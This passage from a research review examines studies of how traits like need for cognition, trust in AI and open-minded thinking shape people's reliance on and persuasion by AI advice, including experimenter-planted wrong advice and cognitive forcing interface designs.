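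Finally, Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments. The odds of solving a puzzle were 16 times higher when the chatbot was set to be right than when it was set to be wrong. They then estimated how much each trait changed this ratio. The table converts these estimates into accuracy for a hypothetical person who starts at 80% when the chatbot is right and 20% when it is wrong.

| Person | Factor applied to the ratio of 16 | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Gap |
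|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on all traits | 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| One standard deviation higher in NFC | 0.83 | 78% | 22% | 57 points |
| One standard deviation higher in intelligence | 0.69 | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| One standard deviation higher in trust | 2.81 | 87% | 13% | 74 points |

The effect of NFC is significant (p = 0.032) but very small. A smaller gap is also ambiguous, because the analysis includes puzzles on which people didn't ask the chatbot. Someone who never asks has no gap, regardless of how they would have judged its answers. The pooled estimate for NFC could therefore come entirely from people asking less often.

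### When the task is the same kind of test as the trait

The puzzles in these experiments are themselves CRT items, so some participants would have given the tempting wrong answer even without the chatbot.

This can make a trait look protective when it is not. Suppose one person would give the tempting answer on 60% of the puzzles unaided, and a more skilled person on 30%. Both switch to the chatbot's answer on half of the puzzles where their own differs. The first person's answers then match the wrong advice 80% of the time (60% plus half of 40%), and the second's 65% of the time (30% plus half of 70%). The odds ratio for the second person relative to the first is 0.46, although the chatbot sways them equally. This difference in skill is larger than one would expect from NFC alone, so the problem should affect the intelligence results more.

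The same problem affects an analysis in which NFC does seem to predict resistance after asking. Shaw and Nave sorted all the cases in which people asked and the chatbot was wrong into three outcomes. In 73.2%, people gave the chatbot's answer ("surrender"). In 19.7%, they rejected it and solved the puzzle, which Shaw and Nave count as "cognitive offloading". In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. Higher NFC was associated with lower odds of surrender relative to offloading (odds ratio 0.46), as was higher intelligence (0.37).

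"Offloading" is a strange name for this, since it usually means handing mental work to a tool, and these people did the work themselves. A bigger problem is that people count as resisting only if they also solve the puzzle. Suppose two people both follow 73% of the wrong advice, but when they reject it, one solves 90% of the puzzles and the other 50%. Their odds of surrender relative to offloading are about 3.0 and 5.4, an odds ratio of 0.56, although they resist equally often. With success rates of 80% and 65%, the odds ratio would be 0.81, so a plausible difference in skill accounts for some of the NFC result but probably not all of it.

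The 0.46 is also further from 1 than the estimates for following in the first two experiments (0.74 and 0.84). Either NFC had a much stronger effect in the third experiment, or the result depends on how responses were counted. Analyzing all rejections, right or wrong, would help settle this.

### Trust, and confidence in oneself

Trust in AI predicted every outcome in the first experiment and both asking and following in the second. Among people who asked in the second experiment, the odds of following were about 2.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. Based on these figures, a study that has room for only one short scale would predict reliance much better with trust than with NFC.

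But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, and a person who had just caught the chatbot making a mistake would have rejected its answer and trusted it less afterwards. The correlation between trust and following the chatbot's answers would then partly reflect the effect of people's behaviour on their trust. Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned AI advice and found that the resulting rise in confidence in the AI did not clearly carry over to the next event, so one short session may not change general attitudes much. Even so, a trust rating given straight after seven puzzles probably still reflects those puzzles.

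In their other experiment, Colombatto and colleagues avoided the problem by asking 200 people about their confidence before each event they had to plan. People requested advice for 81% of the events, and 126 of them requested it every time. Each additional standard deviation of confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about 5, and each additional standard deviation of confidence in one's own planning divided them by about 5. Confidence in the AI also predicted plans slightly more similar to the requested advice (by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), while confidence in one's own planning predicted slightly less similar ones (by 0.03).

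At the end, participants answered more general questions about AI and themselves. Those who rated the AI as more helpful in the experiment had requested advice more often, while self-described good planners had requested it less often. None of the general questions significantly predicted how much people borrowed from the advice. People seem to decide whether to request advice based on their view of AI in general, and how much to borrow based on their view of the specific text they receive. Frequent AI users showed the reverse pattern, borrowing slightly more than others but requesting advice no more often.

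Self-confidence can also lead people to reject good advice. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment on withholding advice, participants rated their financial skill before the task, and the AI's advice was always sound. When the AI advised on every decision, people in the top 30% for self-rated skill switched to its recommendation 38% of the time, compared with 73% for everyone else. When the AI had withheld advice on two earlier decisions, the self-rated experts switched 53% of the time and the others 68%. The increase among self-rated experts differed significantly from the change among the others, whose drop was not significant on its own.

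Each question in this experiment had two good options, and the AI recommended the second to anyone who had already chosen the first, so refusing the advice was not always a mistake. Because the advice could not mislead anyone, the experiment shows only who accepts advice. If the study had given only wrong advice, a researcher would have called the self-rated experts resistant because of their low acceptance.

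### Tasks without a tempting wrong answer

People high in NFC say they enjoy activities like solving CRT puzzles, which may be why they asked for help less often. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports on much duller tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, naming the colour that black and white make, and writing a short thank-you message. The researchers gave 498 American adults four such tasks, with a chatbot available for each, then measured their NFC with six items. Participants used the chatbot on 47% of the tasks.

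The researchers had predicted that people with higher NFC would use the AI less, but found no significant effect (an odds ratio of 0.93 per unit of the score, p = 0.50). The p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.76 to 1.14, which overlaps the interval of 0.45 to 0.93 from Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a small effect of NFC on asking would fit both.

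Attitude to AI did predict use (an odds ratio of 1.30 per unit, p < 0.001). The researchers measured it with four statements, rated from 1 to 10, such as "I believe that AI will improve my work". One statement is about expecting to use AI in future, which is close to asking about the behaviour itself, but the other three predicted use at least as well. NFC and attitude to AI were nearly unrelated (0.07 in this sample), so how much a person enjoys thinking is a poor guide to whether they like AI.

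In a separate sample of 600, people with lower NFC did expect help from an AI or another person to save them more time, about five seconds more for each point lower on the scale. This difference is small compared with the 56 seconds that people expected AI to save on average. Brief experience with the chatbot affected behaviour more than NFC did. In a further experiment, people who had to use the chatbot for the first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had to do the first two alone.

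Unlike these tasks, those in *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) included deliberately wrong advice. The study measured decision style instead of enjoyment of thinking, using a questionnaire with separate scales for vigilance (searching carefully before deciding), hypervigilance (deciding in a hurried, anxious way) and buckpassing (leaving decisions to others). One buckpassing item is "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me."

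The 810 participants, volunteers from 69 countries, judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. They could click to see ChatGPT's verdict and then click again for its explanation. For each person, six verdicts were right and four were wrong. Participants answered ten of the questionnaire items before the task and seven after it.

People looked at the verdict for 30% of the statements. Each additional point on the 12-point buckpassing scale raised the odds of looking by about 6%, or 21% per standard deviation. People low in buckpassing looked 25% of the time, and people high in it looked 33% of the time. The effect was slightly smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.06) after adjustment for age, education, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI. Several of these other variables had larger effects. People who rated their nutrition knowledge as average had 81% higher odds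 of looking than people who rated theirs above average, and people who thought chatbots were usually right had 29% higher odds than those who did not.

Among people who opened an explanation, those who scored higher on buckpassing spent less time on it, and those who scored higher on vigilance spent more. Each difference was just over one second per standard deviation, out of an average of 14 seconds. People who scored higher on buckpassing also reported relying on the AI more, although both measures are self-reports.

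Mei and colleagues conclude that buckpassers are more susceptible to an AI's misinformation, but accuracy did not differ significantly between decision styles. A rough calculation suggests this is because any effect on accuracy would be small. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people who looked at it were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who did not. Even if looking caused the whole 34-point difference, looking 8 percentage points more often would lower a buckpasser's accuracy on these statements by less than 3 points. When the verdict was right, looking that much more often would raise accuracy by about half a point.

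Agreement rates are hard to interpret here too, because people gave the same answer as ChatGPT on 67% of the statements when they had not seen its verdict, compared with 83% when they had.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions that people can't answer by reasoning and that a language model would almost always get wrong, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film. Across five experiments, the 3,132 participants could also decline to answer, an outcome that Shaw and Nave did not measure.

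With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those with access to it. This is a fair test of Shaw and Nave's main result on a different kind of question, and it supports that result. Access to a wrong AI made people less accurate and, in the experiment that measured confidence, far more confident.

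Asking was also much more common than in the CRT experiments. In the two experiments that compared people with and without stakes and let them choose whether to ask, those without stakes asked for advice on about 90% of the questions. Those who earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one asked on about 75% to 82%. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, and stakes still doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%, so the improvement must have come from following the advice less.

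A person who enjoys thinking can still only answer a film question from memory. To resist the AI's wrong answer, they have to notice that the AI probably can't know either, or admit that they don't know. The NFC scale measures neither, so it would probably predict less for film questions than it does for puzzles.

### Comparing the predictors

The table puts the main results side by side. Odds ratios are per standard deviation unless it says otherwise.

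| Study | Predictor and timing | Link with asking | Link with following or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment (238 people with the chatbot) | NFC, 5 items, after the task | 0.65 | Following wrong advice: 0.74, not significant; accuracy despite wrong advice: 1.86 |
| The same | Trust in AI, 3 items, after the task | 1.64 | Following wrong advice: 3.47 |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment (485) | NFC, 5 items, after the task | Lower, not significant | Following advice: 0.84, not significant |
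| *The efficiency-gain illusion* (498) | NFC, 6 items, after the task | 0.93 per unit, not significant | No planted wrong advice |
| The same | Attitude to AI, 4 items, after the task | 1.30 per unit | No planted wrong advice |
| Mei and colleagues (810) | Buckpassing, 6 items, questionnaire split around the task | 1.21; 1.16 and not significant with other variables included | Accuracy: no significant difference |
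| Colombatto and colleagues (200) | Confidence in the AI, before each event | About 5 | Similarity to the advice: +0.02 |
| The same | Confidence in oneself, before each event | About 0.2 | Similarity to the advice: −0.03 |
| Wolczynski and colleagues (455) | Self-rated financial skill, before the task | Advice appeared without a request | Accepting sound advice: 38% of self-rated experts, 73% of others |

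The large figures for confidence don't mean that it is a more important trait than NFC. Colombatto and colleagues asked about confidence in one event just before the person decided whether to request help with it, which gives their questions the advantage over general scales noted earlier. A person's confidence also varies from one event to the next. NFC is supposed to be stable across situations, so it is harder to predict a particular request from it, and its weak link with asking is about what its modest correlations with effort in other tasks would suggest.

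Shaw and Nave's experiments are the only ones in the table that combine an NFC score with deliberately wrong advice. A repeat that used factual questions, collected a first answer before the advice and gave the NFC scale in an earlier session would remove most of the problems described here. It would need a larger sample than theirs, because the effect of NFC on following the advice is probably small and their first experiment could not distinguish a useful effect from none.

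## Interfaces that explain or make people think first

Designers can try to reduce overreliance by having an AI explain its suggestions, or by making people pause to think before they accept one. Both approaches work only if users make the effort to read the explanation or use the pause to think. Who benefits might therefore depend on need for cognition (NFC).

It is less obvious who would benefit most. People who enjoy thinking may get more out of an explanation or a pause. But they might have thought hard anyway, in which case a design that makes everyone think would mostly help other people. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes people as weighing the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain, and an interface can change that effort. If this is right, need for cognition (NFC) should matter most when checking is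 optional and takes some work, and little when nobody is able to check.

### The 2021 experiment

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", known as cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt quick judgments when making decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice, and later studies of need for cognition and interface design usually start from its results.

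In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing each from about ten options. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

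In two comparison designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation, which listed the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each replacement. One of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same explanation but delayed it or made it optional:

- **On demand.** The suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
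- **Update.** Participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** A message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

Each participant worked with two randomly assigned designs. The table shows results for the first choice, finding the main source of carbohydrates, when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
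|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | No advice given | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. People using any of them did worse on these questions than people who had no AI. On the complete answer, which required both choices to match, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the drop was not significant.

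Across questions with right and wrong advice, people identified the main source of carbohydrates about equally often with forcing (57%) and with immediate explanations (56%), so forcing must have reduced correct answers when the AI was right. The averages imply that people followed right advice about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. That gives a d′ of about 0.2 with immediate explanations and 0.5 with forcing, so forcing made people slightly better at telling good advice from bad, and also less inclined to accept any advice.

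### High and low scorers

Buçinca and colleagues planned to check whether the designs helped some people more than others, though they made no formal prediction about it. After the first block of questions, participants answered four NFC items. The researchers split them at the median and compared the designs within each half. These are the results when the AI was wrong:

| | High NFC, immediate explanation | High NFC, forcing | Low NFC, immediate explanation | Low NFC, forcing |
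|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Got both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

All three changes were significant in the half of participants with higher need for cognition, but only the first was significant in the lower half. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing benefits people high in need for cognition more, and warned that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups.

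The data support this only weakly, because the paper analyses each half separately and reports no test of the interaction. In a rough test using the published statistics, none of the differences between the halves is significant. The high half gained 4 points more than the low half on finding the ingredient (standard error about 8), 7 points more on not following the AI (standard error about 11) and 6 points more on getting both choices right (standard error about 4). A study with about 100 people in each half had little chance of detecting differences of this size (see "How a trait score enters the analysis"). Forcing cut overreliance by the same proportion in both halves, about a quarter.

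In the table, people high in NFC who saw immediate explanations followed the AI's wrong choice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people low in NFC. They also followed it more often with forcing. These results contradict the common belief that people high in NFC resist faulty AI. The low half was probably not more sceptical, though. Some of its apparent resistance was error, since its members gave a different wrong answer 38% of the time on these questions, compared with 16% in the high half, and did much worse on the task overall.

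Participants high in NFC, who supposedly benefited most from the forcing designs, trusted and liked them less than immediate explanations. Participants in the low half rated the two about equally.

### Different kinds of explanation

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and three colleagues tested whether leaving out part of an explanation would make people think. In the first experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more, which counts somewhat against the idea that people need to fill in the gaps themselves.

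People high in NFC benefited more from the explanations. The abstract does not report the size of this difference or whether it was planned or tested as an interaction, so the result agrees with the 2021 pattern only in direction. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) describes the two results as similar and adds that people engaged with the forcing design when they felt able to work out the answer, and otherwise relied on the AI.

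A larger test of explanation styles found no effect. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people decided whether to approve eight loan applications. One group worked without AI, one saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four saw these plus an explanation. The explanation could be similar past cases, the weight of each factor, a rule, or the changes that would have reversed the AI's prediction.

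Cau and Spano measured NFC with six items before the task. They predicted that among people who saw explanations, the high-NFC half would decide more accurately and find the task easier. Neither prediction held (p = 0.78 and p = 0.47). The confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 4 points worse to 6 points better for the high-NFC half, so any difference was much smaller than the one in the meal experiment. The study therefore did not find the trait difference of 2021. The comparison between the two halves was planned, but it did not directly test the claim about who gains, because it did not test whether NFC changes the effect of an explanation.

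Few participants could tell good advice from bad in this task. On average, participants followed right advice 69% of the time and wrong advice 77% of the time. The AI displayed high confidence for two of its three wrong predictions but only two of its five right ones, so paying more attention to its confidence would have misled people. Cau and Spano suggest that the task was too complex and unfamiliar for NFC to make a difference.

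They also report that the maze experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* tested, on hard mazes, whether need for cognition (NFC) changed the effect of explanations, and found no evidence that it did. Both results fit the cost-benefit account, but we would also expect them if NFC doesn't matter much.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan before they write a draft. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before a final assessment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, a second had to imagine what would happen if the most important step failed, a third had to do both, and a control group only had to click to proceed. The researchers counted participants as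 overreliant if their written feedback missed the error.

The assumptions question produced the least overreliance and the what-if question the most, and that difference was significant. But no forcing design differed significantly from the control group, so even the average benefit found in 2021 did not clearly replicate.

Participants had completed six NFC items and the 13-item actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scale beforehand. The researchers then tested whether the effect of the designs depended on these scores and on other survey answers, such as trust in AI. Adding all these interactions did not significantly improve the model for changes of opinion (p = 0.08) or for accuracy (p = 0.27). Unlike the 2021 test, this was a proper interaction test, but it was weak because it assessed many terms at once, which can hide a single real effect, and each design had only 45 to 60 people.

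AOT predicted behaviour regardless of design. Participants rated how ready the AI's work was before and after the forcing question, and each additional point on the six-point AOT scale was associated with 40% lower odds of changing that rating. If 20% of people at one level changed their rating, about 13% would at the next level up. A trait defined by willingness to revise one's views may have predicted fewer changes because people who examined the plan carefully the first time had less reason to change their rating, and because the measure counted changes in either direction.

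The result for accuracy is hard to use. Ghosh and colleagues report that people higher in AOT were less accurate (odds ratio 0.72). But in the same model, the assumptions question comes last for accuracy, while it comes first in the raw data. The model also estimates higher accuracy on tasks with errors than on error-free ones, again the reverse of the raw data. The model may have predicted mistakes instead of correct assessments. If so, people higher in AOT were more accurate and people higher in NFC were slightly less accurate, though the NFC result was not significant (p = 0.07).

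### Trust among programming students

*Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026) is relevant to claims that need for cognition helps people use advice selectively, although the study did not vary the interface. In it, 432 undergraduates predicted the output of 14 short Python programs. For each program, a chatbot gave a recommendation with reasons, and six of the recommendations were misleading. Students followed 86% of the misleading recommendations and rejected 2% of the good ones.

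The main outcome was appropriate reliance, the share of all 14 problems on which a student accepted good advice or rejected bad advice. NFC, measured with five items before the task, was essentially uncorrelated with appropriate reliance (0.04). Trust in the chatbot, measured after the task, was strongly negatively correlated with it (−0.42).

The researchers had planned to test whether learner characteristics changed the link with trust. The interaction was significant for NFC (p = 0.040) and for self-rated AI literacy (p = 0.014), but not for two measures of programming skill and confidence. Neither result would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125.

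The NFC interaction is also small. Among students whose trust was one standard deviation below average, those with NFC one standard deviation above average scored about 3 points higher on appropriate reliance than those with NFC one standard deviation below. This difference is less than half a problem out of 14. Among students with high trust, those with high NFC scored about 1 point lower than those with low NFC.

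Pitts and colleagues suggest that even reflective students stop checking once they trust a system. Alternatively, trust may have been partly a result of how the task went, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The interaction could then mean that students high in NFC adjusted their trust more closely to the chatbot's mistakes. Either way, the study by Pitts and colleagues does not show that forcing or explanations help people high in NFC more than others.

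### A calculator that does the work

The clearest interaction with need for cognition is in the opposite direction. Vogrincic-Haselbacher, Behlau and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing decision quality through computer-based decision aids*, asked 206 people to choose the cheapest of 48 mobile phone contracts for a given pattern of use. One group had only the providers' web pages. Another could also use a calculator that ranked the contracts by cost. A third had the calculator and a pop-up message, shown for at least ten seconds, that recommended the calculator as accurate and easy to use.

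The researchers predicted that the calculator would mostly help people low in NFC, and tested the interaction using the full 33-item score instead of a median split. The table gives their model's predicted decision quality, where 1 is the best contract.

| NFC | No calculator | Calculator available | Calculator recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
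| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Without the calculator, people high in NFC chose better contracts than people low in NFC, but this difference disappeared when the calculator was recommended. The interaction between NFC and the calculator was significant when the calculator was recommended (p = 0.022) but not when it was merely available (p = 0.31). The recommendation message also raised use of the calculator from about 73% to 95%, and NFC did not significantly predict who used it.

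This reverses the 2021 pattern, but the forcing designs required more effort from people, while the calculator reduced it. The calculator was also never wrong, since it ranked contracts by the same rules the researchers used to score the choices. Anyone who entered the usage pattern and took the first result would have done very well. If the calculator had sometimes ranked a bad contract first, taking the first result could have hurt people low in NFC instead of helping them.

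### Designing for people low in NFC

For a calculation that software does reliably, the contract study supports simply building the tool and telling people about it. For advice that may be wrong, the evidence gives no good reason to avoid forcing designs for people low in need for cognition. In the 2021 study, forcing nearly tripled how often these people found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, and they did not like the system any less. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might suit them, but none of these studies tested that.

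Thinking first takes mental effort for everyone, however. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a commentator named Riva argues that people usually abandon consumer products that demand this effort, though professionals making serious decisions may accept it. Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only for the few decisions where it is likely to improve the outcome, chosen based on the AI's uncertainty and the user's motivation.

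Some researchers recommend fitting the interface to the user's personality. Ghosh and colleagues suggest more structured prompts for people less inclined to revise their judgments, and Cau and Spano suggest matching explanation styles to traits. Neither study found that a trait changed which design worked, so the data don't yet support these proposals.

Sorting individuals also requires a better questionnaire than comparing groups does. Suppose a short NFC form has a reliability of 0.80 and an app assigns interfaces by splitting users at the median. If scores are normally distributed, about 15% of users would land in the wrong half, and about one in five would switch halves if they answered again. Users who learned that low scorers get extra questions would also have a reason to overstate how much they enjoy hard problems.

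de Jong raises a different objection, about autonomy. A system that decides who needs help with thinking has to assess its users first, and this takes away some of a professional's control over their own development. It may also burden an expert with prompts meant for a novice. He asks whether the system, the employer or the professional should make that decision.

Designers could adapt the interface to each decision instead of to the user's questionnaire score. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* discusses comparing the user's confidence with the AI's, and withholding advice or offering it only on request when the user is more confident. This needs well-calibrated confidence from both the user and the AI, which the loan study lacked. Researchers can still report results separately for people high and low in NFC, as the 2021 study did, to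 check whether a new design helps one group less than the other. Misclassifying some people would make that comparison less accurate, but it wouldn't give anyone the wrong interface.

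## Persuasion and misinformation by AI

In most of the experiments so far, an AI gave an answer and people accepted or rejected it. A chatbot can also argue for its answer, giving reasons and replying to objections for several minutes. Open-minded people might be easier to persuade, even of false claims, because they are ready to change their minds. But open-minded thinking also means weighing evidence, so they might instead respond to good arguments and ignore bad ones.

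High scorers could also just be harder to persuade of anything. The table compares what each account predicts.

| If high scorers are | When the AI argues for something true, they change their minds | When the AI argues for something false, they change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to move | More than low scorers | More than low scorers |
| Better at sorting arguments | As much as low scorers, or more | Less than low scorers |
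| More doubtful in general | Less than low scorers | Less than low scorers |

Discrimination (d′) rises only when people get better at telling true claims from false ones. To measure this, a study needs the AI to argue for both kinds of claim, because people who judge well can't be distinguished from people who are easily persuaded if all the claims are true, or from people who are generally doubtful if all the claims are false.

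### Arguing for right and wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments with both kinds of argument. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, such as which way a helium balloon in a car moves when the car accelerates, and rated their confidence. They got about half right, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. On the first four questions, the chatbot argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

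The chatbot's record mattered only when participants learned after each question whether they had been right. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded participants on the fifth question 89% of the time, against 90% for one that had always been right. In the third experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly with high confidence. A chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time without feedback and 21% with it.

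People were not very good at telling when the chatbot's arguments were right. Across conversations in which its record gave no clue to whether it was right, it won over people who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.33. This gap came mostly from people who were already sure of a right answer. According to the fitted model, the chatbot talked 82% of people out of a right answer they were 50% sure of, but only 60% out of one they were 90% sure of. Confidence made much less difference when people started with a wrong answer, as the chatbot corrected 83% of those who were 50% sure and 77% of those who were 90% sure. So some people did resist false arguments selectively, but apparently because they knew something about the question.

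The researchers ended the first three experiments with a 30-item questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, to see whether a trait also mattered. It contains ten three-item scales, one of which measures need for cognition (NFC). Within single experiments, the total score was only weakly related to who gave way, and the relation was clearly significant only in the third and largest. The estimates were of similar size in all three, so the differences in significance may just reflect small samples.

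Pooling the three experiments gave a clearer result, which came mostly from NFC. For each standard deviation increase in NFC, the chatbot was 3.9 percentage points less likely to persuade a person to change their answer (p = 0.005), and the person's confidence moved 3.6 points less towards the chatbot's answer. After a correction for testing ten scales, the result for confidence was still significant (p = 0.009), but the one for changed answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The effect is modest. The chatbot's success rate differed by about 8 points between people one standard deviation above and below average, whereas feedback cut the always-wrong chatbot's success rate by 27 points.

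The pooled models adjust for whether the chatbot was right, but they estimate one NFC effect for true and false claims together, and the paper reports no test of whether the effect differs between them. By design, the chatbot was wrong in roughly three out of five disagreements in these experiments. Starting from the 81% and 71% above, two quite different patterns would both lower the overall rate by about 4 points:

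| Person | Gives way when the chatbot is right | Gives way when the chatbot is wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average NFC | 81% | 71% | 0.33 |
| Higher NFC, if it brings general doubt | 77% | 67% | 0.30 |
| Higher NFC, if it brings better sorting | 81% | 65% | 0.49 |

General doubt would have helped slightly in these experiments, because the chatbot was wrong so often. The doubter would have ended up with the right answer in just under one more of every hundred disagreements with the chatbot. With an AI that was right in 80% of disagreements, the same doubt would lead to about two fewer right answers per hundred.

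A habit of agreeing with every statement could make NFC look more protective on these three items than it is. But this habit should also show up in the other scales, since 27 of the 30 items count agreement as susceptibility. Two of those scales, on liking advertising and on acting without thinking ahead, had weaker links with persuasion that were not significant after the correction. The habit of agreeing probably explains at most part of the NFC result. The timing is a stronger objection, because participants described how much they like thinking just after winning or losing several arguments.

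Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not help people resist persuasion. The researchers suggest that expertise may be less useful here than willingness to think about the argument. However, expertise barely helped people answer the questions. Each step up the expertise scale raised the odds of a right answer by about 7%, enough to move the chance of a right answer from 49% to about 51%. The questions were designed to be counterintuitive, so the result is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't protect people in general.

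In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 1,192 people 20 headlines or trivia statements each and measured their cognitive reflection. After each item, an AI said whether it was true, and every participant got deceptive advice about half the time. Some participants also saw a short reason written by GPT-3, a far weaker model than current ones. Deceptive reasons persuaded people more than honest ones did.

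The researchers conclude that cognitive reflection and trust in AI do not necessarily protect people. However, they measured cognitive reflection with three puzzles given after the task, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit. Participants did find an explanation less credible when its conclusion did not follow from it, so they were judging the arguments to some extent. The study's labels for which advice was deceptive may not be fully reliable. One example lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the reply that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so the study would count a participant who knew this as deceived.

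### Arguing against a conspiracy theory

The best evidence on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) comes from conversations in which the AI argued for accurate claims. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. An AI summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a chatbot, which argued against the belief or, in the control group, discussed an unrelated topic. Afterwards, they rated the statement again.

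In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) reanalyzed the first of these experiments, in which 623 participants with usable data had also completed a six-item AOT scale. All six items are reverse-scored, including one stating that what you believe to be true matters more than evidence against it, whatever the topic. For a person with average AOT, the conversation lowered belief by 16.0 points more than the control chat did. This effect increased by 3.73 points for each standard deviation of AOT, from 12.3 points at one standard deviation below average to 19.8 at one above.

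The habit of agreeing with everything lowers AOT scores, but it probably doesn't explain this result. People with the habit would presumably be easier to persuade, which would weaken the result.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.009 suggests. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which expresses how much better the data fit a model in which AOT matters than one in which it doesn't. A value of 1 favours neither, and they got 1.09. In this case the Bayes factor has a simple form:

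Bayes factor = plausibility of "no difference" before the data ÷ its plausibility after the data

Here "plausibility" means the height of a probability curve at zero. Before the data were included, the model used a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 points, which has a height of 0.0199 at zero. After the data were included, the curve was centred on 3.72 with a standard deviation of about 1.6, and its height at zero was about 0.018. Dividing the first height by the second gives 1.09.

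The result depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 20, which makes differences of 20 or 30 points per standard deviation of AOT quite possible, although the whole conversation moved people by only 16. An estimate of 3.7 then seems to fit poorly with the idea that AOT matters. With an assumed standard deviation of 5, which seems more realistic, the same data would give a Bayes factor of about 3.3, usually regarded as modest evidence for a real difference.

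The other difficulty is that participants filled in the AOT scale a median of 12 days after the conversation, so people who had given up a belief might have come to see themselves as more open-minded. As checks, Costello and colleagues report that AOT scores were nearly the same in the treatment and control groups (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations) and that the same share of each group returned for the follow-up.

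These checks make reverse causation less likely but can't rule it out. For persuasion to produce the whole association, each point of belief change would have to raise AOT by about 0.01 standard deviations, if belief changes varied about as much as they did in the researchers' newer experiments. An average drop of 16 points would then raise the treated group's AOT by about 0.16 standard deviations, which is within the confidence interval for the difference between the groups (−0.12 to 0.20).

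In a newer experiment, participants rated before the conversation how strongly they agreed that they had seriously considered whether their belief might be wrong. Those who agreed more strongly changed their belief more, by 2.7 points per standard deviation. This fits the AOT result, and the conversation can't have affected their answers. But the association was far from significant after a correction for eight related tests (p = 0.31).

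The evidence that trust in AI moderates the conversation's effect is stronger than the evidence for actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Participants in three experiments (pooled N = 2,594) rated their trust before the conversation. Belief fell by about 3.4 more points for each standard deviation increase in trust. This was nearly the same as for AOT, but the Bayes factor for trust was above 30. Even people with low trust changed their beliefs by almost 11 points.

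An earlier section described the lack of good evidence that high AOT scorers treat evidence against their own side more fairly. Here people faced evidence against something they believed, and high scorers seem to have revised that belief somewhat more, which counts in favour of the scale. However, many conspiracy theories involve claims that evidence can settle, unlike the convictions about values or policy that provoke the most one-sided thinking.

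The chatbot in these conversations argued only against the conspiracy theory, so a larger change among high scorers could mean that they judge evidence well or that they are easier to persuade.

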